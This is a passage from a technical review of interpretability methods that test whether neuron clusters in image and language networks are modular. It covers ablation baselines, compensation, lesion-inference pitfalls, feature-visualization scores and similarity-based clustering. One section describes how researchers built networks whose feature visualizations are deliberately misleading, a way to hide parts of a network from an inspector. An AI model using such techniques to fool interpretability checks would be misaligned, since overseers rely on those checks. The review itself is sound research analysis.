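Morcos and colleagues found that even a neuron's preference for a class is a poor guide to its importance. They scored each neuron or channel by comparing its average activity on its favourite class with its average activity on all the others. Scores range from 0, for no preference, to 1, for activity on only one class. They then ablated each one and measured the effect on the network's loss. In a perceptron trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, and in an ImageNet network the highly selective channels were no more important than the others. Results were similar with a measure that also picks up information about several classes. They note that they tested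 selectivity for classes, and that results might differ for selectivity for simpler features.

### What to put in a neuron's place

A lesion replaces a neuron's activation with another value. Hod and colleagues use zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary and may not be neutral for the network. The main alternatives are *mean ablation*, which inserts the neuron's average activation, and *counterfactual replacement* (also called resample ablation), which inserts its activation on another input, often one that differs from the original in a single respect.

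The choice matters differently for different neurons. Imagine a steady neuron with an activation of 10 on even digits and 12 on odd ones, and a sparse neuron with an activation of 0 on nine images in ten and 10 on the rest:

| Replacement | Steady neuron | Sparse neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, far outside its usual range | 0, its most common value |
| Mean | 11, between its usual values | 1, a value it never takes |
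| Counterfactual | 10 or 12 | 0 or 10 |

Zeroing the steady neuron removes its information about the digit, but also removes a constant input of about 11 that the next layer relies on. Mean and counterfactual replacement keep whatever is constant across a set of inputs and remove only what varies, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). This helps researchers isolate one narrow task, but the result then depends on which inputs they choose for the comparison.

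Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They take two matched inputs of opposite classes and define the dose of an inserted value $v$ as

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the neuron's two activations, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the partner input minus its activation on the input under test. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its signal about the class, and −1 gives it the partner's value. For the steady neuron, $m$ is 11. On an odd digit $\Delta$ is −2, so setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −11. On an even digit $\Delta$ is 2, and the dose is +11. A researcher who zeroes this neuron to remove its signal about the class therefore inserts an extremely strong signal for "even" instead, which exaggerates the correct signal on even digits and contradicts it on odd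 ones.

No replacement is best for every network. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) says that researchers regard zero as harsher than the mean in transformer language models, where all parts read from and write to a shared stream. But Morcos and colleagues found that inserting the mean did significantly more damage than zero in image networks trained on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that many ReLU neurons resemble the sparse one in the table. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes inserting whichever constant harms the network least, so that as much of the remaining harm as possible comes from lost information. It adds that zero ablation is reasonable for networks trained with dropout, because dropout already sets neurons to zero during training. This supports Hod and colleagues' method for their CIFAR-10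 network, although dropout removes scattered neurons instead of whole clusters.

They zero the random groups too, so the harshness of zeroing doesn't automatically favour either kind of group. It could still bias the comparison if clustering puts steadily active neurons in some groups and rarely active ones in others. Reassuringly, *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) found that zeroing the activations of a network's parts changed the outputs in a similar way to halving them. Estimates of each part's contribution based on halving also predicted the effects of zeroing.

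### When other neurons compensate

A lesion can also change what the surviving neurons contribute. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one of a language model's attention layers, which move information between words, caused another to increase its effect and partly make up for the loss. This happens without relearning, because the network's weights stay fixed during the test.

Ahmad and colleagues offer a simple explanation for why a later neuron can appear to compensate for a lesion. Suppose neuron A adds 3 to the score of the correct answer, and neuron B, in a later layer, responds to A by subtracting 1. Lesioning A removes the 3 but also stops B from subtracting 1, so the score falls by only 2. B appears to compensate for the loss of A, although it has only stopped responding to it.

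Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the strength of their intervention on these neurons and measured how the contributions of 81 later components changed. The contributions of 68 components changed reliably and roughly linearly with the strength of the intervention. Of these components, 52 opposed the main signal and 16 reinforced it. These links were already active in the intact models. The study covers only one task, but nothing in the mechanism is specific to language.

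Hod and colleagues lesion subclusters within a single layer, so any opposing neurons in later layers stay in place. The fall in accuracy could therefore understate what a subcluster contributes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) accepts that compensation makes ablation an unreliable measure of how much a part matters, but argues that ablation can still separate important parts from unimportant ones. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even when compensation shrinks their measured effects. Borderline parts are more likely to be misjudged. This argument applies better to the Fisher statistic than to the effect measure, because the Fisher statistic depends mostly on the groups that rank near the top.

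### From damage to function

Even accurately measuring the effects of damage doesn't reveal what the damaged part did. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated early home-computer chip that engineers understand completely. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor", since the transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that a particular game happens to need.

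The class range has the same problem. Classes are outputs of the classifier, just as games are outputs of the chip, and neither need match an operation inside the system that produces them. Importance has a similar weakness, because neurons can be necessary in a network whose task has no meaningful sub-tasks. Morcos and colleagues found that, as neurons were removed, networks that had memorized random labels lost accuracy faster than networks that had learned real ones.

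Jonas and Kording accept that lesions would reveal more if researchers could make the chip repeat a single operation. They also accept that lesioning larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, could roughly separate functions, although they would not call this understanding. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes a similar point with an imaginary study of computers damaged by hammer blows. The study correctly finds that a working display requires the video card, but it doesn't explain how the computer works. This is partly encouraging for clusters of neurons, because clusters are larger pieces than single neurons, and learning which cluster does which job would be progress even if we didn't know how each one worked.

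Double dissociation, which seems to offer a way to do this, can also fail. In *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) simulated damage to a network of connections between the thalamus and the cortex. They found that every conventional kind of inference from lesions, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong parts.

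Lesions can mislead partly because one part can inhibit another. Suppose part B suppresses a behaviour and part A inhibits B. Lesioning A lets B stop the behaviour, so A appears to produce it. Lesioning B as well restores the behaviour, a kind of recovery neuroscientists call the Sprague effect. If part C likewise inhibits part D, which suppresses a second behaviour, then separate lesions to A and C will produce a perfect double dissociation, even though neither part carries out the behaviour that its lesion abolishes.

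### Lesioning several parts together

Lesioning B after A exposes the mistake, which is a reason to combine lesions. The 2020 forerunner lesioned pairs of important subclusters in different layers. If a subcluster in an earlier layer stopped mattering once a later one was gone, the paper conjectured that all the earlier subcluster's information passed through the later one. By this reasoning, subclusters of the same cluster seemed to send information to each other, as their strong connections would suggest. Another possible explanation is that the later subcluster's lesion had left little accuracy to lose.

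Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, lesioned a small network that they had evolved to play Space Invaders. The intact network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. When they lesioned one neuron at a time, removing neuron 0 made almost no difference, even though this also removed the neuron's connection to itself. But when they cut one connection at a time, cutting that same connection crippled the network and did more damage than any other cut.

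They then calculated each neuron's *Shapley value*, which comes from a game theory method for dividing a group's result among its members. The method lesions the neurons one after another in a random order and records how much the score changes each time. A neuron's Shapley value is the average change from lesioning it over many orders, in this case 1,000. For example, if two neurons are copies and either one is enough to earn 10 points, lesioning one alone doesn't change the score. But in half of all orders, its copy has already been lesioned, so lesioning it lowers the score by 10 points. Each copy therefore has a value of 5. In the Space Invaders network, neuron 0 had the highest value.

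Clusters make this approach practical for larger networks. A network with 32 clusters has more than four billion possible combinations of lesions, but testing 1,000 random orders would take about 32,000 tests. However, many of these tests measure a network with most of its clusters missing, and its behaviour may be a poor guide to that of the intact network.

Researchers who defend lesion studies generally accept that single lesions can mislead, and argue for better experiments. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* describes brain studies that now combine hundreds of patients and trace symptoms to connected networks instead of single regions. Young and colleagues showed that lesions could reveal, reliably and in detail, which parts of a simple network contributed to which functions, once they defined the functions precisely and took the connections into account. Béna and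 Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, acknowledge the problems with single lesions and double dissociations but still regard ablation as a central tool. A lesion is an intervention, so unlike a correlation between activity and behaviour, it can show that a part affects performance.

In an artificial network, an experimenter can silence exactly the chosen neurons, restore them, and repeat the test on as many inputs as necessary, which is rarely possible in brains. Choosing what to measure is still difficult. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that causal experiments on circuits need to be accompanied by a careful breakdown of the behaviour. In the digit-sum task, an experimenter could lesion a cluster, change only the left digit, and check whether the network's answer still changes correctly, then do the same with the right digit.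 If one lesion removed only the response to the left digit and another removed only the response to the right, we would learn far more about the clusters' functions than we would from a fall in overall accuracy.

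## Feature-visualization tests of whether clusters respond to one thing

Feature visualization tests whether a group of neurons is coherent by searching for a single image that excites the whole group, whereas lesion tests measure how much a network depends on the group. Hod, Casper and colleagues (2021) used feature visualization in *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the study with the lesion tests. They applied it to the same kinds of network, except that they used VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, instead of ResNet18.

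### Finding an image that excites a group

Training changes a network's weights and leaves the images alone. Feature visualization does the opposite. The program starts with an image of random noise, passes it through the network, and adds up the sizes of the sums that the chosen neurons compute before ReLU. For a subcluster $c$ and an image $x$, this total is

$$S_c(x)=\sum_{i\in c}|a_i(x)|$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the sum computed by neuron $i$. (A channel computes one sum at each position in the image, so the program adds up the sizes of all of them.) The program then works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it:

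$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives this rule for a single neuron or channel and notes that it searches only for a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve. A very different image might do better. Hod and colleagues took 100 steps with a refined version of the rule, randomly shifting and resizing the image along the way. They call the final total the *visualization score*.

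A high score suggests shared features because one image can strongly activate many neurons only if they respond to compatible patterns. Suppose a group has ten first-layer neurons with no biases, each neuron's squared weights sum to 1, and the image's squared pixel values must also sum to 1. If the neurons are identical, an image that matches their weights gives each a weighted sum of 1, so the score is 10. If they detect ten unrelated patterns, the best image is a blend of all ten, which gives each neuron a weighted sum of about 0.32 and the group a score of about 3.2.

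Because the score ignores signs, five copies of a neuron and five exact opposites would also score 10. An image that gives each of the first five a sum of 1 gives each of the others −1, which ReLU turns into zero, so an image can get a high score while leaving half the group inactive. Hod and colleagues regard neurons with strongly opposed responses as highly coherent, which is reasonable if both kinds track the same feature.

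A more serious problem is that large weights can raise a group's score more than shared features do, as with the rescaled neurons described earlier. Ten unrelated neurons with weights four times as large would score 12.6, more than the ten perfect copies. One remedy would be to divide a group's score by the total its neurons reach when an image is optimized separately for each. The copies would then score 1 and the unrelated neurons 0.32, whatever the size of their weights.

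The second measure uses the same image but looks at the network's output. The network's final step, called the softmax, turns its outputs into a probability $p_j$ for each class, and the *output entropy* measures how widely these probabilities are spread:

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$$

With ten classes, the entropy is 0 if the network puts all the probability on one class and 2.30 if all classes are equally likely. If one class gets 90 percent and the others share the rest equally, it is 0.54. Low entropy would suggest that the group's neurons all serve the same class. But like the class range in the lesion tests, this measure can miss other kinds of function. A group that detects wheels might produce an image full of wheels, which the network could label as a car or a truck.

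### Small differences that rank highly

These results are for clusters found from the weights of the whole network. A Fisher statistic above 0.98 means that more subclusters than expected ranked near the top of their random control groups. An effect measure indicates coherence when it is above 1 for the score or below 1 for entropy.

| Network | Score: Fisher statistic | Score: effect measure | Entropy: Fisher statistic | Entropy: effect measure |
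|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST perceptron | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| MNIST convolutional | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 VGG | 1.46 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| ImageNet VGG-16 | 1.72 | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet VGG-19 | 1.91 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

The evidence that some subclusters are unusually easy to excite with one image is fairly consistent. Across five networks, each divided in four ways, 15 of the 20 Fisher statistics for the score were significant, including all eight for the two ImageNet networks. Four of the five non-significant results came from the small MNIST convolutional network.

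The differences are mostly small. If all subclusters were alike, the effect measure of 1.04 in VGG-16 would mean that they scored about 9 percent above random groups, and the 1.06 in VGG-19 would mean about 13 percent. In the MNIST perceptron, the average difference is less than 1 percent. Small differences can still produce high rankings because each score is a sum over many neurons, so random groups of the same size tend to get similar totals. In VGG-16, the standard error of the effect measure was 0.005 for the score, compared with 0.050 for importance.

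The exception is the CIFAR-10 network when its neurons are clustered by correlated activity. These clusters had Fisher statistics of 2.34 (whole network) and 2.67 (layer by layer), with effect measures of 1.33 and 1.38. Their scores were roughly double those of random groups. The effect measures stayed between 1.33 and 1.38 when Hod and colleagues used 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16, so the number of clusters doesn't explain them.

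Clusters based on the weights of the same network look much worse, with an average effect measure of 0.87. Idle channels could explain this, as they could the lesion results. If 38 percent of the subclusters scored close to zero, the same share assumed in explaining the lesion results, the rest would need a Fisher statistic of 2.34 and an effect measure of 1.40 to produce the reported totals. Those values are close to the results for clusters based on activity. This doesn't prove that the idle channels exist, but the same assumption could explain both sets of results.

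Output entropy gave almost no evidence that clusters respond to one thing. Only 4 of its 20 Fisher statistics were significant, with p-values between 0.013 and 0.025, close enough to the threshold that dependence between subclusters could have produced them. The most favourable effect measure, 0.93, corresponds to entropy about 13 percent below that of random groups. For clusters based on the weights of the whole CIFAR-10 network, entropy was about 28 percent higher than for random groups, so the network was less certain of the class of their images. In the two ImageNet networks, every effect measure was within 0.01 of 1. Hod and colleagues conclude that subclusters tend to perform coherent sub-tasks that are not specific to a class. The scores support a weaker claim, that some subclusters contain neurons that a single image can excite together, usually slightly more than it can for random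 groups.

### Two digits side by side

Neither measure identifies the feature that a group shares. To test whether clusters match a known part of a task, Hod and colleagues used the digit-sum task, with a dataset they call halves-MNIST. Each image shows two randomly chosen digits side by side, squeezed to half their width, and the label is the last digit of their sum. For example, an image of a 7 and a 6 has the label 3.

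This task has an obvious division of labour, because the network can read the digit in each half of the input separately but must then combine the two to get the answer. If the digits are chosen independently and every digit is equally common, knowing only the left digit leaves all ten possible answers equally likely.

Hod and colleagues trained perceptrons on this task and clustered them in the same four ways. They then made a picture of each first-layer subcluster using a different method, adapted from Watanabe (2019). Across the test images, they calculated the rank correlation between each neuron's sum before ReLU and each pixel's brightness. A neuron's correlations form a picture that shows which parts of the input it responds to.

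Averaging these pictures directly would hide some groups. The pictures for two neurons with opposite responses to the left digit would cancel out and leave a blank image. The method therefore goes through the neurons one at a time and reverses the sign of any picture that is, on balance, more opposed than similar to the others. After 20 passes, it averages the pictures.

Almost all the subclusters responded mainly to one half of the image. Feature visualizations of random groups from the same layer were less one-sided. This is the study's clearest example of clusters matching a recognizable part of the task, and clusters based on weights showed it as well as clusters based on activity.

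When clusters are based on weights, the clustering method partly explains why they respond to one half of the image. The graph of a perceptron includes the input pixels as nodes, so neurons with strong connections to the left half tend to be clustered with the left-hand pixels, and they will also correlate with those pixels. But the network still had to contain neurons that favored one half. If each neuron had drawn equally on both halves, it would have been hard for any grouping to produce such pictures. The pictures also show only where a group's input comes from. A group that responds to the left half might recognize the digit, or it might detect a few strokes that later layers combine.

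Later layers should look different because they have to combine information from both halves of the image. Hod and colleagues describe one way to do this, using a hidden neuron for each of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The neuron for "3 on the left, 4 on the right" has a weight of 1 from each of those two digits and a bias of −1. It outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise, and passes its signal to the output for 7. A test for one-sided responses would miss this neuron's precise function because the neuron responds to both halves, so the halves-MNIST result is evidence only about the first layer.

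### Are the clusters sets of copies?

In the ten-neuron example, exact copies got the highest possible score for weights of that size. High visualization scores might therefore mean only that clustering groups near-copies of the same neuron. Hod and colleagues raise this objection themselves and give two replies.

Their first reply is that copies are active at the same time, so clustering by activity should find them better than clustering by weights does. If copies explained the results, clusters based on activity should do reliably better, but in four of the five networks they don't. In VGG-19, for example, the effect measures were 1.06 and 1.10 for clusters based on weights and 1.05 and 1.08 for clusters based on activity.

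This is false in the CIFAR-10 network, where the effects were 0.87 and 1.01 for weights but 1.33 and 1.38 for activity. It is also the only network that Hod and colleagues describe training with dropout, which encourages networks to store the same information in several neurons. The largest effects in the study therefore occur where we would expect them if the objection were right. The reply has a weakness in the other networks too, because near-copies have similar weights as well as similar activity. The two methods might get similar scores there because they find near-copies equally well.

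The second reply relies on versions of the CIFAR-10 network trained without dropout or a penalty on large weights. These should contain fewer copies, and Hod and colleagues report that they show more importance and coherence in many instances. But the lesion results for these versions duplicate their visualization results. The standard errors for importance suggested that the duplicated numbers came from the visualization tests, and the standard errors in the other half of the table suggest the same. They range from 0.010 to 0.015, much closer to the regularized network's errors for output entropy (0.008 to 0.012) than to its errors for class range (0.021 to 0.042). Filan's 2024 dissertation still has the same numbers in both places.

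If the figures do come from the visualization tests, they weaken the reply. Each cell below gives the Fisher statistic for the score, followed by the effect measure:

| Source of the clusters | With dropout and weight penalty | Without either |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, whole network | 1.46, 0.87 | 1.27, 1.03 |
| Weights, layer by layer | 1.00, 1.01 | 0.94, 0.99 |
| Activity, whole network | 2.34, 1.33 | 1.48, 1.03 |
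| Activity, layer by layer | 2.67, 1.38 | 1.76, 1.05 |

All four Fisher statistics fall without dropout and the penalty. Clusters based on activity go from scoring about twice as high as random groups to scoring 7 to 10 percent higher. Only clusters based on the weights of the whole network improve on average. This is roughly what one would expect if copies had produced most of the large effects. If the figures really come from lesions, the study has no visualization results for these versions, and the second reply doesn't address how coherently their clusters respond to images.

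Besides copies, idle channels could also explain the drop. A penalty on large weights can leave channels idle, and separating these from working channels can raise scores even without shared features. Suppose a layer has five clusters of working channels and one cluster containing all the idle ones, and that random groups score half as high as working clusters because they include some idle channels. Each working cluster then ranks first with an effect measure of 1.33, while the idle cluster ranks last with 0. The averages are a Fisher statistic of 3.1 and an effect measure of 1.11, although the working channels have nothing in common. This could account for part of the result in the regularized network, but the real effects of 1.33 and 1.38 are larger than the example's average of 1.11.

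Removing idle channels and merging near-copies before clustering would show whether high scores come from those channels and copies or from real cooperation between different neurons. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) concludes more broadly that image classifiers are often highly clusterable and locally specialized, and the result would affect how well that conclusion holds. Some high scores probably reflect more than copying, since VGG-16 and VGG-19 show consistent differences with both kinds of clustering. But those differences are small, and copies could still be their cause.

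### Synthetic images and real ones

Feature visualization can also mislead because the optimized image may be unlike anything the network normally processes. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualizations are unrelated to how the networks behave on photographs.

One method makes the visualization of a feather-detecting unit show a donut. It adds a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, which is easy because visualization starts from noise. When the input is a photograph, the classifier blocks the donut signal and lets the feather signal through to the unit. When the input is synthetic, it does the reverse, so the optimization receives only the donut signal and produces a donut. Using this method to rearrange the visualizations of every unit in the last layer of an image classifier reduced its accuracy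 only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

In the second method, which needs no classifier, Geirhos and colleagues added units with biases so negative that no photograph in the training data activates them. A visualization still can, because visualizations usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. With these silent units, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy. One image would therefore strongly activate any group of units drawn from that layer, even though the units still respond differently to photographs.

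These are deliberate manipulations, which matter mainly if someone wants to hide part of a network from an inspector. But Geirhos and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. They reasoned that a good visualization of a cat unit should activate much the same units in each layer as photographs of cats. They used the similarity between two cat photographs as the upper limit and photographs from different classes as a comparison. They found that the network processed visualizations largely along different paths from photographs. They also proved that visualizations are guaranteed to be reliable only if one already knows a lot about the network. They still consider the method useful for studying what parts of a network represent.

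The cluster tests avoid some of this criticism because nobody has to interpret the images, and random groups of neurons get synthetic images too. But a high score shows only that some image can excite the neurons together, not that photographs do. Hod and colleagues also optimized the pixels directly, without any penalty to keep the images natural.

Their own results suggest that the gap between synthetic and real images can matter. Activity-based clusters group neurons whose responses to real images rise and fall together or in opposition, so they should score well if the score measures the same thing. In the CIFAR-10 network they do, although copies and idle channels might be the reason. In the MNIST convolutional network, their effect measures were 0.93 and 0.92, both more than ten standard errors below 1, which means they scored roughly 13 percent below random groups. Either neurons that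 respond together to real digits can be harder to excite together with a synthetic image, or differences in the neurons' strength are distorting the score. Either would make the score a doubtful measure of coherence in that network.

Newer methods try to keep visualizations closer to real images. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) note that visualizations often contain artifacts or repetitive patterns. They guide the optimization with statistics of the features that real images produce and measures of which signals in the network are relevant, which makes the resulting images easier for people to understand. Applying this method to clusters would partly answer the objection, because a group could no longer get a high score from a pattern that never occurs in photographs.

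A simpler check would use real photographs instead of synthetic images. An experimenter could run the network on several thousand test photographs, divide each neuron's response by its typical size, and record the highest total that each subcluster reaches on any one photograph. Comparing these totals with those of random groups would show whether the neurons in a subcluster respond together to the kind of images the network was trained to classify. The photographs with the highest totals would give a first idea of what those neurons respond to.

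## Clustering neurons by what drives them and by what they affect

A neuron's function could mean what it responds to, which feature visualization mostly tests, or how it affects the network's output, which lesions test. The two kinds of test would tend to agree if neurons that respond to the same things also had the same effects. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, checked whether such neurons do have the same effects. They grouped the neurons of small trained networks by *upstream similarity*, which is how similarly inputs drive two neurons, and by *downstream similarity*, which is how similarly two neurons affect the output or the loss (the error score that training minimizes). They then compared the groups.

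### Four measures of similarity

Each measure compares two neurons, $i$ and $j$, in the same layer, using $K$ test images. *Covariance* measures whether their activations rise and fall together from one image to another:

$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i\right)\left(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j\right)\right|$$

Here $h_i(x_k)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on image $k$, and $\bar h_i$ is its average over all images. Because of the absolute value, neurons with opposite responses count as similar.

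*Input sensitivity* measures whether changes to the same pixels affect both neurons:

$$S^{\text{in}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_p}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

The derivative $\partial h_i/\partial x_p$ is the rate at which neuron $i$'s activation changes as pixel $p$ gets brighter, starting from image $k$. Covariance and input sensitivity are the upstream measures.

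*Output sensitivity* is the downstream counterpart. It measures whether changing the two neurons would move the same outputs $y_c$, which are the network's scores for the classes before the softmax:

$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{c}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

The other downstream measure uses the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives, of the loss $L$:

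$$S^{\text{hess}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|$$

This value is large if changing neuron $i$ alters how much neuron $j$ matters to the loss. Lange and colleagues took the idea from Lipson, who argued in 2007 that a part of a system is less modular the more its effect depends on other parts. The Hessian here is taken with respect to the network's activations, rather than its weights as in most machine learning uses.

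Neurons with large activations can have a high covariance with many others because of their scale alone. Each measure therefore also has a normalized version:

$$\hat S_{ij}=\frac{S_{ij}}{\max\left(\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}},\,\varepsilon\right)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This makes eight measures in all. Normalized covariance is simply the size of the ordinary correlation. The tenfold rescaling of a ReLU neuron described earlier would multiply its covariance with other neurons by ten and divide its output sensitivity by ten, but it would leave the normalized values unchanged. Lange and colleagues kept the unnormalized versions too, because there is evidence that larger variations in activity matter more for learning.

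### Neurons that respond alike and push different outputs

Suppose we rewire the earlier toy network. I1 now drives H1 and H2, and I2 drives H3 and H4. H1 and H3 feed O1, while H2 and H4 feed O2. All these weights are 1, and there are no others. Each input is either 1 or 3 with equal probability, independently of the other, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. The similarities are then:

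| Pair | Covariance | Input sensitivity | Output sensitivity | Loss Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 and H2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H1 and H3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H1 and H4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

H1 and H2 always have the same activation, so the upstream measures group them as identical. But H1 affects only O1 and H2 affects only O2, so the downstream measures pair H1 with H3. Both groupings describe the network correctly. Whether H1 and H2 have the same function depends on whether "function" refers to what drives a neuron or to what it affects.

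The choice of loss can also matter. With a softmax over only two classes, raising O1 has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering O2, so all four neurons would be equally similar under the Hessian measure. With ten equally likely classes, H1 and H2 would be only a ninth as similar as H1 and H3.

### From similarities to clusters

Lange and colleagues treat the similarities between neurons as the edge strengths of a graph, leaving out each neuron's similarity to itself. They then look for the grouping with the highest modularity score Q, which is the share of similarity inside groups minus the share expected by chance. Using similarity avoids one difficulty with applying Q to weight graphs, because two neurons in the same layer can be similar even though no weight connects them.

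Finding the best grouping exactly is impractical, so they use a two-stage search. It starts with all the neurons in one group and repeatedly splits groups in two with a spectral method, keeping only the splits that raise Q. It then picks neurons at random and tries moving each one to every other group, or to a new group of its own. It is more likely to accept moves that raise Q, but it sometimes accepts one that lowers Q slightly, which can help it avoid getting stuck on a mediocre grouping.

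Unlike Hod and colleagues, Lange and colleagues don't choose the number of clusters in advance. A layer of 64 neurons could have up to 64 clusters, but their search rarely found more than 6. They count clusters with a formula that gives less weight to very small ones, so two groups of 32 neurons count as 2 clusters, while a group of 60 and a group of 4 count as about 1.3.

They warn that a high Q doesn't necessarily mean a modular design in the engineering sense. The chance level in Q comes from the theory of networks with random links, and it isn't obvious that this level also describes how similar two neurons should be by chance.

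### Four predictions that failed

For their main experiment, Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, to classify MNIST digits. They trained nine networks at each of 30 settings of *regularization*, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Nine of the settings varied an L2 penalty (on the sum of the squared weights), seven varied an L1 penalty (on the sum of the weights' absolute values), and 14 varied the probability of dropout. The researchers discarded 21 networks with less than 80 percent accuracy, all very heavily regularized, and kept 249. For comparison, they analyzed 500 untrained networks with random weights.

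The published version of the study added networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer and networks with five hidden layers. Before running the experiments, Lange and colleagues wrote down four predictions, and all four turned out to be wrong to some degree:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Dropout lowers Q by spreading functions over many neurons | Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did |
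| The L2 penalty has little effect on Q | It raised Q |
| The L1 penalty raises Q by thinning the links between groups | Its effect was surprisingly weak |
| All the similarity measures give broadly consistent results | Upstream and downstream measures found different clusters |

The dropout result matters most for the tests described so far. Dropout made Q much higher but hardly changed the number of clusters, so the clusters must have become more distinct. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout makes neurons redundant, so that those in the same cluster behave like near-copies of one another. This redundancy makes sense as a defence against dropout. If dropout switches off half the neurons at random, having five copies of a neuron reduces the chance of losing its signal from 1 in 2 to 1 in 32.

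The conclusion is still an inference from the similarity scores. A more direct test would replace one neuron's activation with a rescaled version of its neighbour's and check whether the network's outputs change. But the finding supports the objection that high coherence scores may reflect duplicate neurons, particularly in Hod and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which they trained with dropout. Lange and colleagues suggest that it may also explain why Filan and colleagues found that dropout made weights more clusterable. In that case, some of the structure in a weight graph would come from redundant neurons and would tell us little about how the network divides its task.

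The effect was much weaker in the wider networks. In those networks, the L1 penalty also raised Q for the downstream measures, until the penalty became strong enough to damage accuracy. In the five-layer networks, dropout affected upstream Q most in the early layers and downstream Q most in the later ones. Dropout therefore may not create the same amount of redundancy in every network, or in every layer of one network.

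### Agreement within families but not between them

Lange and colleagues compared two groupings of the same layer using a score between 0 and 1 that is high when one grouping predicts the other well. On average, the upstream measures largely agreed with one another about which neurons belonged together, and so did the downstream measures. But the upstream clusters agreed little with the downstream clusters. The same pattern appeared in the wider and deeper networks.

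Two very different groupings can have almost the same Q, so a low agreement score could mean only that each measure allows several good groupings. A reviewer raised this point, and the published version includes a further test, which takes the best clusters for one similarity measure, calculates their Q with another, repeats this in the opposite direction and averages the two values. In the rewired toy network, the grouping {H1, H2}, {H3, H4} has a Q of 0.5 for upstream similarity and −0.5 for downstream similarity, the worst possible transfer. In the real networks, the test broadly confirmed the division between the families.

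Agreement among the downstream measures was mostly present before training, whereas agreement among the upstream measures appeared only with training. The formulas suggest why. In a ReLU network, the outputs change linearly with the activations of a hidden layer as long as no later neuron switches on or off. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the Hessian for one image is therefore

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}=\sum_{c,d}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_i}\left(p_c\delta_{cd}-p_cp_d\right)\frac{\partial y_d}{\partial h_j}$$

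where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$, and $\delta_{cd}$ is 1 if $c$ and $d$ are the same class and 0 otherwise. If we replace the bracket with $\delta_{cd}$ alone, we get output sensitivity. An untrained network gives every class a probability of about 0.1, so the bracket is about 0.09 when the classes match and −0.01 when they don't. The two downstream measures are then almost the same calculation, and their agreement says little about what a network has learned.

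The upstream measures differ more. The pixels at the edges of MNIST images are almost always black, so the weights from them hardly affect covariance. Input sensitivity still counts those weights, because it measures what would happen if the pixels changed. These weights start out as large as any others, but penalties on weights shrink them during training because they do nothing to reduce the loss. This probably brings the two measures closer together, which would fit Lange and colleagues' finding that even the upstream measures agreed little under weak regularization but agreed closely under strong regularization.

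Training also slightly increased the agreement between upstream and downstream clusters. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect a much larger increase. It argues that a model learns to distinguish inputs only because this helps it produce the right outputs, so the features that separate inputs must also help separate outputs. Even if that is true, the clusters need not match, because a feature can be useful for many outputs and an output can depend on many features. In the rewired toy network, for example, both inputs are useful for both outputs, yet the upstream and downstream clusters have nothing in common.

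### What this means for clusters found from weights

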